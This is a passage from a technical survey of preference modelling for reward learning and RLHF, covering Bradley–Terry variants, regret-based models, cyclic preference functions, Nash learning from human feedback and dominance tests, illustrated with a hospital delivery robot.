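This is the formula for the standard Bradley–Terry model. The correction τ is largest for outcomes that beat almost everything. Their win rates are all close to 100%, so the rates hardly distinguish excellent outcomes from very good ones.

Their method trains a diffusion model, a generative model often used for images, on the winners and losers. It estimates τ from a separate Bradley–Terry fit, then generates samples by following the corrected slope with added random noise. They tested it on simulated experts with 1,000 comparisons per dimension. On five targets with two or four dimensions, its error was at least half below that of an earlier method on one measure and at least a quarter below on another. With 16 dimensions, the error on the first measure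 was only slightly lower, at 5.00 compared with 5.50.

In a more realistic test, the language model Claude 3 Haiku answered 220 comparisons about what houses in California are like. The density fitted to its answers resembled real housing data in several respects. These answers expressed beliefs about which house was more plausible, and it is natural to think of a belief as a probability distribution. But when the answers express preferences, the distribution is an assumption about how people choose.

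The method also requires a noise level for the answers. Doubling the assumed noise squares every share before rescaling, which creates the same ambiguity as the choice of f. Mikkola and colleagues recommend training on one individual's comparisons instead of pooled data if the density will be used as a reward model.

Some researchers use the term "human preference" for a different distribution. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) takes the distribution of preferred responses as the target. If those responses were the winners in the table, the target would be 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. This approach doesn't assume a choice rule, but the distribution depends on which options people were offered. If the manager had compared Run E with bad runs more often, Run E's share would be higher even though the manager's preferences were the same.

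### Learning a target language model

The idea of a density also suggests a different goal for training. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, a 2025 paper later retitled *Beyond RLHF* (2025), assume that there is an ideal language model π\* and that people choose between responses a and b to a prompt according to its probabilities:

$$
P(a\succ b)=\frac{\pi^*(a)^\gamma}{\pi^*(a)^\gamma+\pi^*(b)^\gamma}.
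$$

The exponent γ is a constant, usually between 0 and 1. This is Dumoulin and colleagues' rule with f = γ and g = 0.

On this view, the designer should rely less on the starting model as the number of comparisons grows, reducing the penalty β towards zero. But without a penalty, the best policy under the standard method is always to give the single response with the highest reward. If the designer keeps the penalty, the model never fully reaches π\*. *Beyond RLHF* corrects this by adding a reward for *entropy*, a measure of how varied the responses are. With the right weight on entropy, the best policy is π\*.

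The paper offers two other methods. One trains the language model directly to predict the comparisons, much as DPO does. The other fits a reward model first, then trains the language model to reproduce the reward model's comparison probabilities. For all three methods, the paper proves that the trained model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from π\* shrinks at a rate of 1/n or faster, where n is the number of comparisons. The proofs assume that π\* is among the models the method can learn and that the compared responses sufficiently cover those π\* would generate.

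The guarantee is better for the method with the entropy reward than for the one that resembles DPO. Yun and colleagues use this to explain why reinforcement learning often outperforms DPO in practice. This is only suggestive, because a method with a lower upper bound on its error doesn't necessarily have a lower error. The larger question is whether π\* is the right target. Variety is useful in a chatbot, but a robot that could always achieve Run A should do so.

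Comparisons can also help when the designer already has samples from the target distribution. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) considers a learner who sees pairs of samples and is told which is more probable. For a bell curve with an unknown centre, each answer shows which side of the midpoint between the two samples the centre is on. With n error-free answers, the range of possible centres shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With the samples alone, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduces it tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Noisy answers also reduce the error, but with the standard estimators it still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

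### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

So far, each score has applied to a whole outcome. In reinforcement learning, people often compare short fragments of trajectories, and the usual model assumes that they judge a fragment by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people are more likely to judge the decisions in the fragment. The researchers measure these decisions by *regret*, how much worse the robot's actions are, on average, than the best actions available.

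Suppose the delivery robot's speed doesn't affect where it goes next. One fragment shows two slow steps on the ward and another shows two fast steps in the street. Their rewards are 4 and 2, so the usual model predicts that the manager prefers the ward fragment 88 per cent of the time. But the robot didn't choose where it was, and it did the right thing at every step in both fragments. The regret is therefore zero in both, and the regret model predicts an even split.

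Regret also accounts for where a fragment leads. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first fragment has the higher sum of rewards because it ends before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

To see how people judge, the researchers taught participants a game in which a van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who understood the game. On comparisons held back from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answers people gave. The regret model predicted better, but neither predicted well, and the evidence comes from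 one simple game.

If the manager judges by regret but the program assumes summed reward, the fitted numbers will be these, up to a constant:

| Place | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Street | −1 | 0 |
| Lobby | −1 | 0 |
| Ward | 0 | −5 |

Each number is the *advantage* of an action, which is its value compared with the best action in the same place. A follow-up paper by the same group, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), proves that using exact advantages as rewards preserves the best policies. This substitution is a case of potential shaping, with the best achievable future reward as the potential. It can also speed up learning, because the learner can tell immediately from each step's number whether the action was right.

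But the table no longer records that a slow step on the ward is worth more than a fast step in the street. If the hospital later lets the robot choose where to go, the robot would choose the ward if it used the original rewards, but would be indifferent between the ward and the street if it used the advantages.

Even unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of equally long fragments can't determine the constant, because adding the same number to every step raises both totals by the same amount. This doesn't matter for the five-step robot, but it does if a job ends when the robot completes its delivery. Adding 1 to every number in the table then rewards the robot for carrying on forever, and subtracting 1 rewards it for finishing as soon as possible, however badly.

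The follow-up tested this in 90 small grid worlds, comparing a program that treats the learned advantages as rewards with one that takes the action with the highest advantage. Their performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the program that did better was the one the researchers predicted, based on whether the robot could earn a positive total by going round in a loop. Including fragments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for each extra step, pushes the constant towards the right value. Even then, Knox and colleagues warn, the program often ends up with an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task.

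Even if people judge fragments by summed reward, their comparisons can fail to identify a suitable reward function. One reason is the unknown constant. Another is that error-free answers reveal only the order of the totals, which can leave open which policy is best, as the earlier lottery examples showed. And if each fragment has only one step, the comparisons give no information about how much the future should count. By contrast, Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret and the program assumes regret, unlimited comparisons of all pairs identify a reward function whose best policies are correct.

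The regret model assumes people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful when the task is hard for them. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either decisions or results, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. The hospital could ask the manager "In which clip did the robot make better decisions?" or "Which clip had the better result?", and should store the question with the answer.

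## Compact models that still compare outcomes in pairs

A single score per outcome can't reproduce a cycle, and a full list needs an answer for every pair. A *pairwise preference function* is a compromise between the two. It takes two outcomes, A and B, and returns a number f(A, B), which is positive if the person prefers A and negative if they prefer B. A number further from zero means a stronger or more probable preference.

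Any such function should satisfy

$$
f(A,B)=-f(B,A).
$$

Mathematicians call this property *skew-symmetry*. It means that which outcome is preferred doesn't depend on the order in which they are compared, and that f(A, A) is zero, so no outcome is preferred to itself. If f is the logarithm of the odds, the chance that the person chooses A is σ(f(A, B)). Skew-symmetry then ensures that the chances of choosing A and B add up to 1.

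The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this rule, with f(A, B) = r(A) − r(B). It also requires that f(A, B) + f(B, C) = f(A, C), which is why the manager's odds for Run A over Run D and for Run D over Run E also fixed the odds for A over E. A model without this second rule can represent cycles.

### A cycle from two numbers per option

In the earlier example of a robot judged on position, speed and stability, P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. To store this cycle, a designer can give each option two numbers, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. The three points are 120 degrees apart:

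| Option | Angle | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| R | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If A has the numbers a₁ and a₂ and B has b₁ and b₂, the preference between them is the *cross product*

$$
f(A,B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1 .
$$

On this circle, the cross product is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. For P and Q, it is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The angles from Q to R and from R to P are also 120 degrees, so those two preferences are also 0.87. Each option therefore beats the next about 70 per cent of the time. Doubling the radius quadruples every preference and raises the win rate to 97 per cent.

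The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every outcome's second number is 1, because the cross product is then a₁ − b₁. All the points lie on a horizontal line above the centre, so they span less than half a turn and can't form a cycle, which requires points all the way round the centre.

The cross product can also compare lotteries without extra storage, because a lottery's point is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' points. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces functions of this type to a classical generalisation of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility that allows preference cycles.

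### Storage grows with outcomes, not pairs

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that a table of choice probabilities for n outcomes has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while the Bradley–Terry model has n − 1 free parameters. A model with two numbers per outcome, such as the cross product, stores 2n numbers. For the delivery robot's 7,776 runs, the table has 30,229,200 entries, Bradley–Terry has 7,775 parameters and the cross product has 15,552 numbers.

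Two numbers per outcome can represent only some patterns of preference. For more complicated ones, the designer can give each outcome several pairs of numbers and add up their cross products. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with enough numbers this method reproduces any skew-symmetric table exactly.

However, a model with this guarantee doesn't save any space. Their smaller construction, which requires an even number of outcomes, gives each outcome as many numbers as there are outcomes. The robot's runs would take about 60 million numbers, twice as many as the table. Using eight numbers per run reduces the total to 62,208, but by the same counting argument as before, the model can then fit only preferences with a suitable structure.

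### The general preference model

Zhang and colleagues use cross products to compare responses from language models. Their *general preference model* adds two components to an existing language model. One uses the prompt and a response to calculate the response's *embedding*, a list of numbers like the coordinates above, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The other uses only the prompt to set the weight of each pair of coordinates. The preference between two responses is the weighted sum of the cross products. Nobody has to store the embeddings, because the network can calculate them for any response, including new ones.

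Models that take both responses as input together can also represent cycles, but they require one network run per pair. Comparing 16 responses takes 120 runs, or 240 if the designer tries both orders. The general preference model requires only 16 runs, one per response, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

Models that read both responses can also rank them differently when their order is swapped. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Running the model in both orders and taking half the difference between the two results enforces skew-symmetry but doubles the computation, whereas the cross product is skew-symmetric automatically.

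To test the model on cycles, the researchers constructed four datasets from rated responses. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The general preference model predicted 100 per cent of the comparisons correctly, and a Bradley–Terry model between 50 and 63 per cent. No ranking of three options in a cycle can get more than two of the three comparisons right, so the Bradley–Terry model could have reached at most about 67 per cent, although Zhang and colleagues compare its results to random guessing. The test shows that the general preference model can learn cycles, but not how often people have them, since the researchers built the cycles themselves.

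They also used RewardBench, a benchmark in which a model has to pick the better of two responses. With a small language model as the base, Bradley–Terry was 74.9 per cent accurate and the more flexible model was 82.3 per cent accurate. With a larger one, accuracy rose only from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the version with the highest average did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry on safety and reasoning. RewardBench labels one response to each prompt as better, so a single score could in principle get every comparison right. The improvement therefore can't come from representing cycles, and may simply be because the more flexible model is easier to train.

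The evidence is weaker still for the language models that Zhang and colleagues trained with these preferences. GPT-4-turbo judged the trained models' responses against its own. In all 12 settings, training with the general preference model gave a higher win rate than training with Bradley–Terry, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But the responses were longer, in one case by 65 per cent, and language-model judges tend to favour long responses. After a correction for length, the general preference model did worse than Bradley–Terry in 10 of the 12 settings.

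### Separating scores from cycles

Most preferences probably contain a lot of ordinary ranking and few or no cycles. Suppose P, Q and R form a cycle and a fourth option, S, beats all three. Two numbers per option can't represent this, because S beats only the options less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and options that all lie within half a turn can't form a cycle.

Four numbers per option are enough to represent both the cycle and an option that beats all its members. P, Q and R keep their coordinates and each get 0 and 1 as their third and fourth numbers, while S gets 0, 0, 2 and 1. The new numbers cancel out between P, Q and R, so the cycle remains, and S beats each of them by 2, which means it wins 88 per cent of the time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that at least four numbers are necessary. They also argue that, however many numbers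 the designer allows, some complicated cycles cannot be represented together with an option that beats all their members.

Their alternative gives each response a score as well as an embedding:

$$
f(A,B)=\big[r(A)-r(B)\big]+c(A,B),
$$

where c is a sum of cross products. They rely on a result from game theory that any preference function of this kind splits in exactly one way into a difference of scores and a remainder that averages zero for every outcome. An outcome's score is its average preference over all outcomes, including itself. In the example, S has an average of 1.5 and the other three have −0.5. The difference of 2 accounts for all of S's wins, and only the cycle is left over.

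The split makes the model easier to inspect, since a designer can see how much of a verdict comes from the ranking. Huang and colleagues report that it also predicts preferences better than both Bradley–Terry and the general preference model on RewardBench 2, with a gain of 1.23 per cent for one small language model. The language models they trained with it had higher win rates too, but they also changed the training method, so those results don't isolate the benefit of the new preference function.

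These functions, like a single score, don't distinguish indifference from conflict. Recording the difference would require a second function, such as Flanigan and Si's r, whose value stays the same when the two runs swap places.

### Why language-model training still favours single scores

Recent work on reward models mostly recommends training them on pairs but having them score each output on its own. One reason is that comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image and other visual generation, uses single scores to train the generator for this reason.

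Making fewer comparisons takes less computation, but then an output's reward depends on which outputs it is compared with. P gets a high reward if the program compares it only with Q and a low one if the program compares it only with R. *RewardAnything* (2025) raises a similar concern about Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into scores and can be unstable when preferences contain cycles.

The other reason is that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms need one number for each response. *IRPM* (2026) points out that pairwise verdicts have to be converted into calibrated scores before these algorithms can use them. It therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model to train a reward model on pairs, and the trained model then scores each response separately. *PaTaRM* (2025) also scores responses one at a time. It learns from pairs because consistent absolute ratings are often noisier than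 comparisons and more expensive to collect.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends single scores for reinforcement learning, filtering large datasets and picking the best of many responses. It recommends pairwise models when candidates are close in quality and people or programs can compare them more reliably than they can rate them.

Models that read both responses together need more evaluations than a reward function, but embedding models don't, because they also evaluate each response once. It is harder to avoid reducing preferences to a single number per response. When Zhang and colleagues train a language model, they average each response's preference over a group of responses from the current model. If the group were P, Q and R, each would average zero, so the training signal would lose the cycle that the stored model still contains.

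### Relative value functions

Small functions of two outcomes have also been used to estimate the value of charitable projects and other very different things. A *relative value function*, proposed in 2023, is a program that takes two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. Swapping the items inverts the ratio, so its logarithm is skew-symmetric whenever the values are positive.

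Suppose the items are 1 dollar, 5 dollars, a 0.001 per cent risk of death and a 0.005 per cent risk of death. The estimator is fairly sure that 5 dollars is worth 4.7 to 5 times as much as 1 dollar, and that the larger risk is 4.7 to 5 times as bad as the smaller one. But the cost of the smaller risk could be from 10 to 10,000 dollars. The program can calculate all six ratios from these three estimates. The ratios between the two amounts of money and between the two risks are precise, but any ratio of a risk to an amount of money is very uncertain.

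The program draws many random samples and uses the same draw everywhere within a sample. In one sample, the smaller risk might cost 200 dollars and the larger one 960. In another, they might cost 6,000 and 29,400. Both costs are about 30 times higher in the second sample, but the ratio between them only changes from 4.8 to 4.9.

A list that values every outcome in a single unit can lose information about how two outcomes compare. Suppose someone values 1 dollar at 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life and 5 dollars at 0.005 to 500 minutes. If a program treats these as 90 per cent ranges of independent lognormal distributions, it calculates a 37 per cent chance that 1 dollar is worth more than 5 dollars. The ratio of the two values, which should be about 5, has a 90 per cent range of 0.0015 to 17,000.

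David Johnston, commenting on the proposal, asked whether a single utility function underlies the table of ratios. If each item has one uncertain value, and the estimator records how these values vary together, dividing one value by another gives any ratio in the table. The table would then only display a joint distribution over ordinary values. Defenders of the format accept this, but reply that in practice, lists in a single unit almost never include the correlations.

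The reply is a good argument for storing correlations, but not for storing ratios. In the example, the program stores a dollar value for every item and divides one by another when someone asks for a comparison. The shared draws preserve the correlations, and would still do so if the program returned the values themselves.

The pairwise form mainly helps the people making the estimates. They can compare similar items precisely without first agreeing on a unit for everything. One person can estimate climate projects and another nuclear-risk projects, and a single comparison between the two groups is enough to link their estimates. People who disagree about that comparison may still agree on most of the others.

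As Johnston says, estimating the joint distribution is difficult. The example is easy because its estimates are either independent or simple multiples of one another. He also points out that the ratios don't provide a value for an amount outside the list, such as a 0.01 per cent risk of death. For that, the program needs a rule that relates the size of a risk to its value, and the new estimates depend mostly on that rule.

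Ratios also need a meaningful zero, which ordinary utilities lack. Run A is worth 7 and the slow run 4. Adding 10 to both values doesn't change the manager's preferences, but it lowers the ratio from 1.75 to 1.21. Relative value functions therefore need a baseline, such as not receiving the money or not facing the risk. Ratios can also mislead when values are negative, because the larger risk has about five times the value of the smaller one but is worse. Returning both values on a common scale, instead of their ratio, avoids this problem.

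A joint distribution over values, unlike a cross product, gives a consistent ranking in every sample. The majority preferences across samples can still form a cycle, as the manager's choices did over three shifts. But the three majorities in such a cycle can average at most 67 per cent, whereas the cross product with the doubled radius reached 97 per cent. Relative value functions suit someone whose values are consistent but uncertain, while the general preference model can also represent a cycle of strong preferences.

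### Shared rewards with weights for each group

When a cycle comes from pooling people who disagree, a designer can keep consistent preferences for each group instead of storing the cycle. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with one shared *reward vector* and a short set of weights for each group. The vector gives each step several numbers, one for each value that people care about. For the delivery robot, it might be:

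| Step | Safety | Promptness |
|---|---|---|
| Street, slow | 0 | 0 |
| Street, fast | 0 | 2 |
| Lobby, slow | 0 | 0 |
| Lobby, fast | 0 | 2 |
| Ward, slow | 4 | 0 |
| Ward, fast | −8 | 2 |

A group that gives safety and promptness a weight of 0.5 each has the original reward table, with 2 for a slow step on the ward and −3 for a fast one. A group with weights of 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for promptness assigns 0.4 to the slow step and 1.0 to the fast one, so it prefers the fast step.

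The hospital stores 12 numbers for the vector, two weights per group and a record of who belongs to which group. Separate reward tables would take six numbers per group, so the shared vector saves space only if there are at least four groups. The shared vector also gives every group the same definition of safety, so the hospital can see that the groups disagree about how much safety matters, not about which steps are safe.

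Each person says which of two trajectories is better for each value and which they prefer overall. The method fits both kinds of answer with the Bradley–Terry model. It repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, then adjusts the weights and the shared vector. People also compare new trajectories from the policies being learned, so that the comparisons cover behaviour the robot might produce.

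Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people in two small worlds. The first had 15 firefighters with five sets of weights for professionalism and for saving lives above all else. The program usually found four groups, and each group's weights predicted, on average, 97 per cent of a member's held-out preferences. In the second, 28 people with 14 sets of weights judged a car on achievement, safety and comfort, and four to six groups predicted 91 per cent. An earlier method that learns a reward vector but doesn't look for groups predicted 92 per cent in the first world and 89 per cent in the second.

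The shared definitions were less accurate in the second world, where the learned reward for comfort matched only 75 per cent of people's judgements about comfort. Good predictions also didn't guarantee the right behaviour. In the firefighter world, fewer than half of the learned sets of weights led to a policy exactly among the best possible trade-offs, although most came close.

These tests favoured the method because the simulated people shared one definition of each value and combined the values by a weighted sum, as the method assumes. Real values may also be hard to separate. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give each individual their own weights and note that correlations between values make the weights harder to learn in a route-choice task. If the safest runs were always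 the slowest, for example, the manager's choices might fit many different weights. Fixed weights also cannot represent a nurse who wants promptness to count only once a run is safe enough.

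## Getting a decision out of stored preferences

If the robot knew exactly which run each choice would produce, and the manager's list had no cycles, choosing would be easy. The robot would look up which of the first two runs the manager prefers, compare that one with the third, and so on through the rest. Finding the best of N runs this way takes N − 1 look-ups, or 7,775 for the five-step robot. No method can guarantee the right answer with fewer, because every run except the best has to lose at least one comparison.

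Gaps in the list do little harm here. If the robot changes its favourite only when the manager strictly prefers the new run, it still ends with a run that no other run beats. Any earlier run that beat the final favourite would also have beaten the favourite it was compared with. Several runs may be unbeaten, though, and the order of the list determines which one the robot finds.

### Choosing between lotteries

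In fact the robot chooses between lotteries over trajectories, and a list that compares only the trajectories themselves doesn't settle most of those choices. Suppose Run A is the best outcome, Run B is the worst, and the run that is slow at every step falls between them. If Run A has a utility of 1 and Run B has a utility of 0, a fifty-fifty gamble between them is worth 0.5. The robot should take the slow run for certain if its utility is 0.9 and gamble if its utility is 0.1, even though the ranking of the three runs is the same in both cases.

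The designer can't fix this by adding lotteries to the list, because even three outcomes can form infinitely many lotteries. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, one number per outcome is enough, and the proof shows how to find the numbers. The designer offers the manager the earlier choice between the slow run for certain and a lottery that yields Run A with probability p and Run B otherwise. The slow run's utility is the value of p at which the manager is indifferent, which is 0.7 if the manager agrees with the reward table.

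The designer can find the switching point by starting at 50 per cent and moving to the middle of the remaining range after each answer. After seven answers, that range is less than one percentage point wide.

Substitution then justifies averaging utilities. Suppose a policy yields the slow run half the time and Run A half the time. The manager considers the slow run exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of Run A, so by the independence axiom the designer can replace the slow run with that gamble. The policy is therefore equivalent to an 85 per cent chance of Run A and a 15 per cent chance of Run B. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the manager prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

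Measuring the other 7,774 runs separately would take about 54,000 answers, or just over three days at five seconds each. If the designer assumes a stationary reward, four measurements are enough, or about 28 answers. The best run is five slow steps on the ward and the worst is five fast steps there, and these two fix the scale. The designer then measures a run of five identical steps for each of the other four combinations of place and speed. A manager who agrees with the table gives 0.8 for the fast runs in the street and the lobby and 0.6 for the slow ones. Dividing these values by five gives the reward for each step.

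The procedure depends on the axioms. A manager who would not accept any risk of a patient's death never switches, so the search approaches 100 per cent without finding a number. People also tend to give certain outcomes extra weight, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s, so the slow run's measured utility may be too high. Comparing two uncertain lotteries, instead of a lottery and a certain outcome, reduces this problem.

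### Planning with a reward

The robot can use utilities to compare two policies, but there are too many policies to compare one by one. A policy that sets a speed for each place at each of five steps involves 15 choices, so there are 32,768 such policies. For 20 steps there are about 10¹⁸.

A reward on single steps allows a shortcut called *backward induction*. The robot starts with the last step, where it only has to pick the speed with the higher reward in each place. It then moves back one step at a time and calculates

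$$
V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big],
$$

where V_h(s) is the most the robot can expect to earn from step h onwards if it is in place s. The sum is the average value of the next place, which the robot has already worked out.

The new lift from earlier shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose a slow robot in the lobby reaches the ward 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up in the street, while for a fast robot these chances are reversed. From the street the robot always goes to the lobby, and once on the ward it stays there. With the original six rewards, the values are:

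| Step | Street | Lobby | Ward | Best speed in the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Fast |
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 | Fast |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6 | Slow |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.44 | 8 | Slow |
| 1 | 6.44 | 7.32 | 10 | Slow |

At step four, going fast in the lobby earns 1 immediately and 1.2 on average afterwards, while going slowly earns nothing immediately and 1.8 afterwards, so going fast is better. At step three, going slowly is better because two steps remain after the lobby, which makes the ward worth more.

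At each step, the robot evaluates two speeds in each of three places, which makes six combinations. It therefore needs 30 evaluations for five steps, although there are 7,776 possible trajectories. For 20 steps, it needs 120 evaluations, and there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible trajectories.

The shortcut works because all histories that lead to the same place at the same step have the same best continuation. This isn't guaranteed with a general utility over trajectories. If the manager cares about the cleaning mat, the best move from the lobby can depend on where the robot was before. When any detail of the past may matter, the robot has to treat every history separately. Working backwards still gives the right answer, but it takes 9,330 evaluations for five steps and about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ for 20.

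Most real preferences probably need only a little memory. Recording whether the wheels are clean at most doubles the number of evaluations, to 60 for five steps and 240 for 20. Including an extra number for each pair of successive places, as in the earlier sum, takes no more evaluations than the plain reward, because the robot can add that number when it averages over the next place.

### Cycles and mixed choices

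Even the simplest method, going through the options one by one and keeping the winner of each comparison, fails when preferences form a cycle. If P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, the option considered last always wins, so whoever orders the list decides the outcome.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace "the best option" with a policy that no other policy beats on average. Two imaginary players each choose a policy, a person compares one outcome from each, and the player whose outcome the person prefers wins. The policy to look for is

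$$
\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),
$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that the person prefers an outcome of π to an outcome of π′. If both players use π\*, neither can do better by switching, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*. With finitely many options, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, and because the game is the same for both players, it wins at least half the time against any opponent.

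If P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each 70 per cent of the time, the solution is to choose each option with probability one third. Against P, this mixture wins 50 per cent of the time, which is the average of 50 per cent when it draws P, 30 when it draws Q and 70 when it draws R. It also wins 50 per cent of the time against Q and against R. Always choosing P would lose to R 70 per cent of the time.

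When the cycle is uneven, the equilibrium can favour an option other than the one with the biggest win. Suppose P beats Q 90 per cent of the time, while Q beats R and R beats P only 60 per cent of the time. The equilibrium then chooses R two thirds of the time and P and Q one sixth each. P's big win makes it the obvious choice for an opponent, and R beats P. If one option beats all the others, as S did earlier, the equilibrium always chooses that option.

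Munos and colleagues see a further advantage of the Nash solution when the cycle comes from a group, because small changes in the group's makeup change the solution only slightly. In their example, one group prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group makes up 30 per cent of the population and the others 35 per cent each, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs scores response 1 slightly higher than the others. A language model trained only to maximise that score then gives only response 1. If the first group grows to 36 per cent and the others shrink to 32 per cent each, the language model gives only response 2. The Nash solution moves from 35, 35 and 30 per cent for responses 1, 2 and 3 to 32, 32 and 36 per cent.

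The policy that wins most comparisons may not have the highest average score, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose one policy scores 10 on a fifth of jobs and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 1. The first averages 2, but under the Bradley–Terry model the second wins 58 per cent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues treat such disagreements as a reason to maximise preference directly. But counting wins ignores how much better the occasional excellent result is, and a hospital might care about that a great deal. Bradley–Terry scores don't resolve the disagreement either, because they measure how reliably people choose an outcome, not what risks they would take to get it.

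Drawing lots is also more convincing when a system makes many choices than when it makes only one. A chatbot that answers millions of people can give each group its preferred response some of the time. A robot that makes one delivery ends up with a single option that would have lost to another in a pairwise comparison, and a manager whose preferences form a strong cycle may object whichever option is drawn.

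### Computing the mixture

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces this solution to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. For a short list of options, a linear program finds it exactly from the table of pairwise preferences.

For language models, researchers approximate the equilibrium by training a model against other versions of itself. In many such methods, the individual policies keep cycling and only their average approaches the equilibrium, so the designer would have to store every past version. Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the current model plays against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that, for policies stored as tables, the latest policy converges without averaging to the equilibrium of a modified game, which penalises each player for moving away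 from the starting model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) offers another algorithm for this problem, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same penalised game to diffusion models.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to a language model's answers without changing the model. Its Best-of-Nash method draws N candidate responses, compares every pair with a preference model, and solves the linear program for those candidates. A second method replaces the linear program with repeated updates that raise each response's weight in proportion to how well it does against the current mixture. Both methods clearly improved on the unmodified model on three datasets, and on a summarisation dataset they matched the win rate of a model with further training.

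They also prove how far the result can fall short. If ε is the typical error of the preference model and C measures how badly the language model's samples cover the possible responses, then with enough candidates no opponent can win more than

$$
\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3\varepsilon C}{2}
$$

of the time. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. C works out as 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. For three equally likely responses and an error of 5 percentage points, 45 samples guarantee that no opponent wins more than 72.5 per cent of the time. For a language model with an astronomical number of possible responses, C is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

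Against a fixed opponent, each of the delivery robot's runs has some chance of winning, which acts as a utility over whole runs. But unless this chance happens to be a sum over steps, the robot can't use backward induction on its six table entries, and it has to plan again whenever the opponent changes.

### Deciding when outcomes are incomparable

Drago and colleagues look for decisions that are safe whatever the missing numbers are. In their terms, one policy *dominates* another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function compatible with the person's preferences. The dominance is strict if its expected utility is also higher under some of those functions.

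If the manager has ranked every trajectory, the robot can test this without choosing any utilities. It lists the trajectories from best to worst and adds up each policy's probabilities from the top. Policy π dominates π′ if its running total is never lower. In the earlier example with four trajectories, the totals are:

| Trajectories included | π | π′ |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Best two | 0.7 | 0.5 |
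| Best three | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |

π leads at first but falls behind at the third line, so neither policy dominates the other. The test works because the difference in expected utility equals the sum of the differences in running totals, each multiplied by the gap in utility between that trajectory and the next. If no difference is negative, no choice of gaps can make the sum negative. If one is negative, a large enough gap at that point reverses the decision. The test takes one pass through the trajectories.

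When some trajectories are incomparable, π must pass this test for every complete ranking that agrees with the manager's judgements. There can be up to 7,776! such rankings for the robot. Drago and colleagues have no efficient method for this case and conjecture that it is computationally hard.

The conjecture seems too pessimistic when difficulty is measured against the number of trajectories. A set of trajectories can be the top part of such a ranking exactly when it includes everything the manager prefers to any of its members. The robot therefore only has to check whether π gives each of these sets at least as much probability as π′. There may be very many sets, but the robot can find the one where π falls furthest behind by solving a *minimum-cut* problem, a standard network problem that takes time polynomial in the number of trajectories. This makes the test practical for 7,776 trajectories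 but not for 3.7 × 10¹⁵, which are too many even to list.

An equivalent way to show that π dominates π′ is to pair each portion of probability under π′ with an equal portion under π on a trajectory at least as good. For instance, the three speed rules from the conditional preference network leave most pairs of runs unranked, but if speed doesn't affect where the robot goes, "fast except on the ward" still dominates "fast everywhere". Each run under "fast everywhere" has an equally likely counterpart under "fast except on the ward" that goes through the same places and is at least as good.

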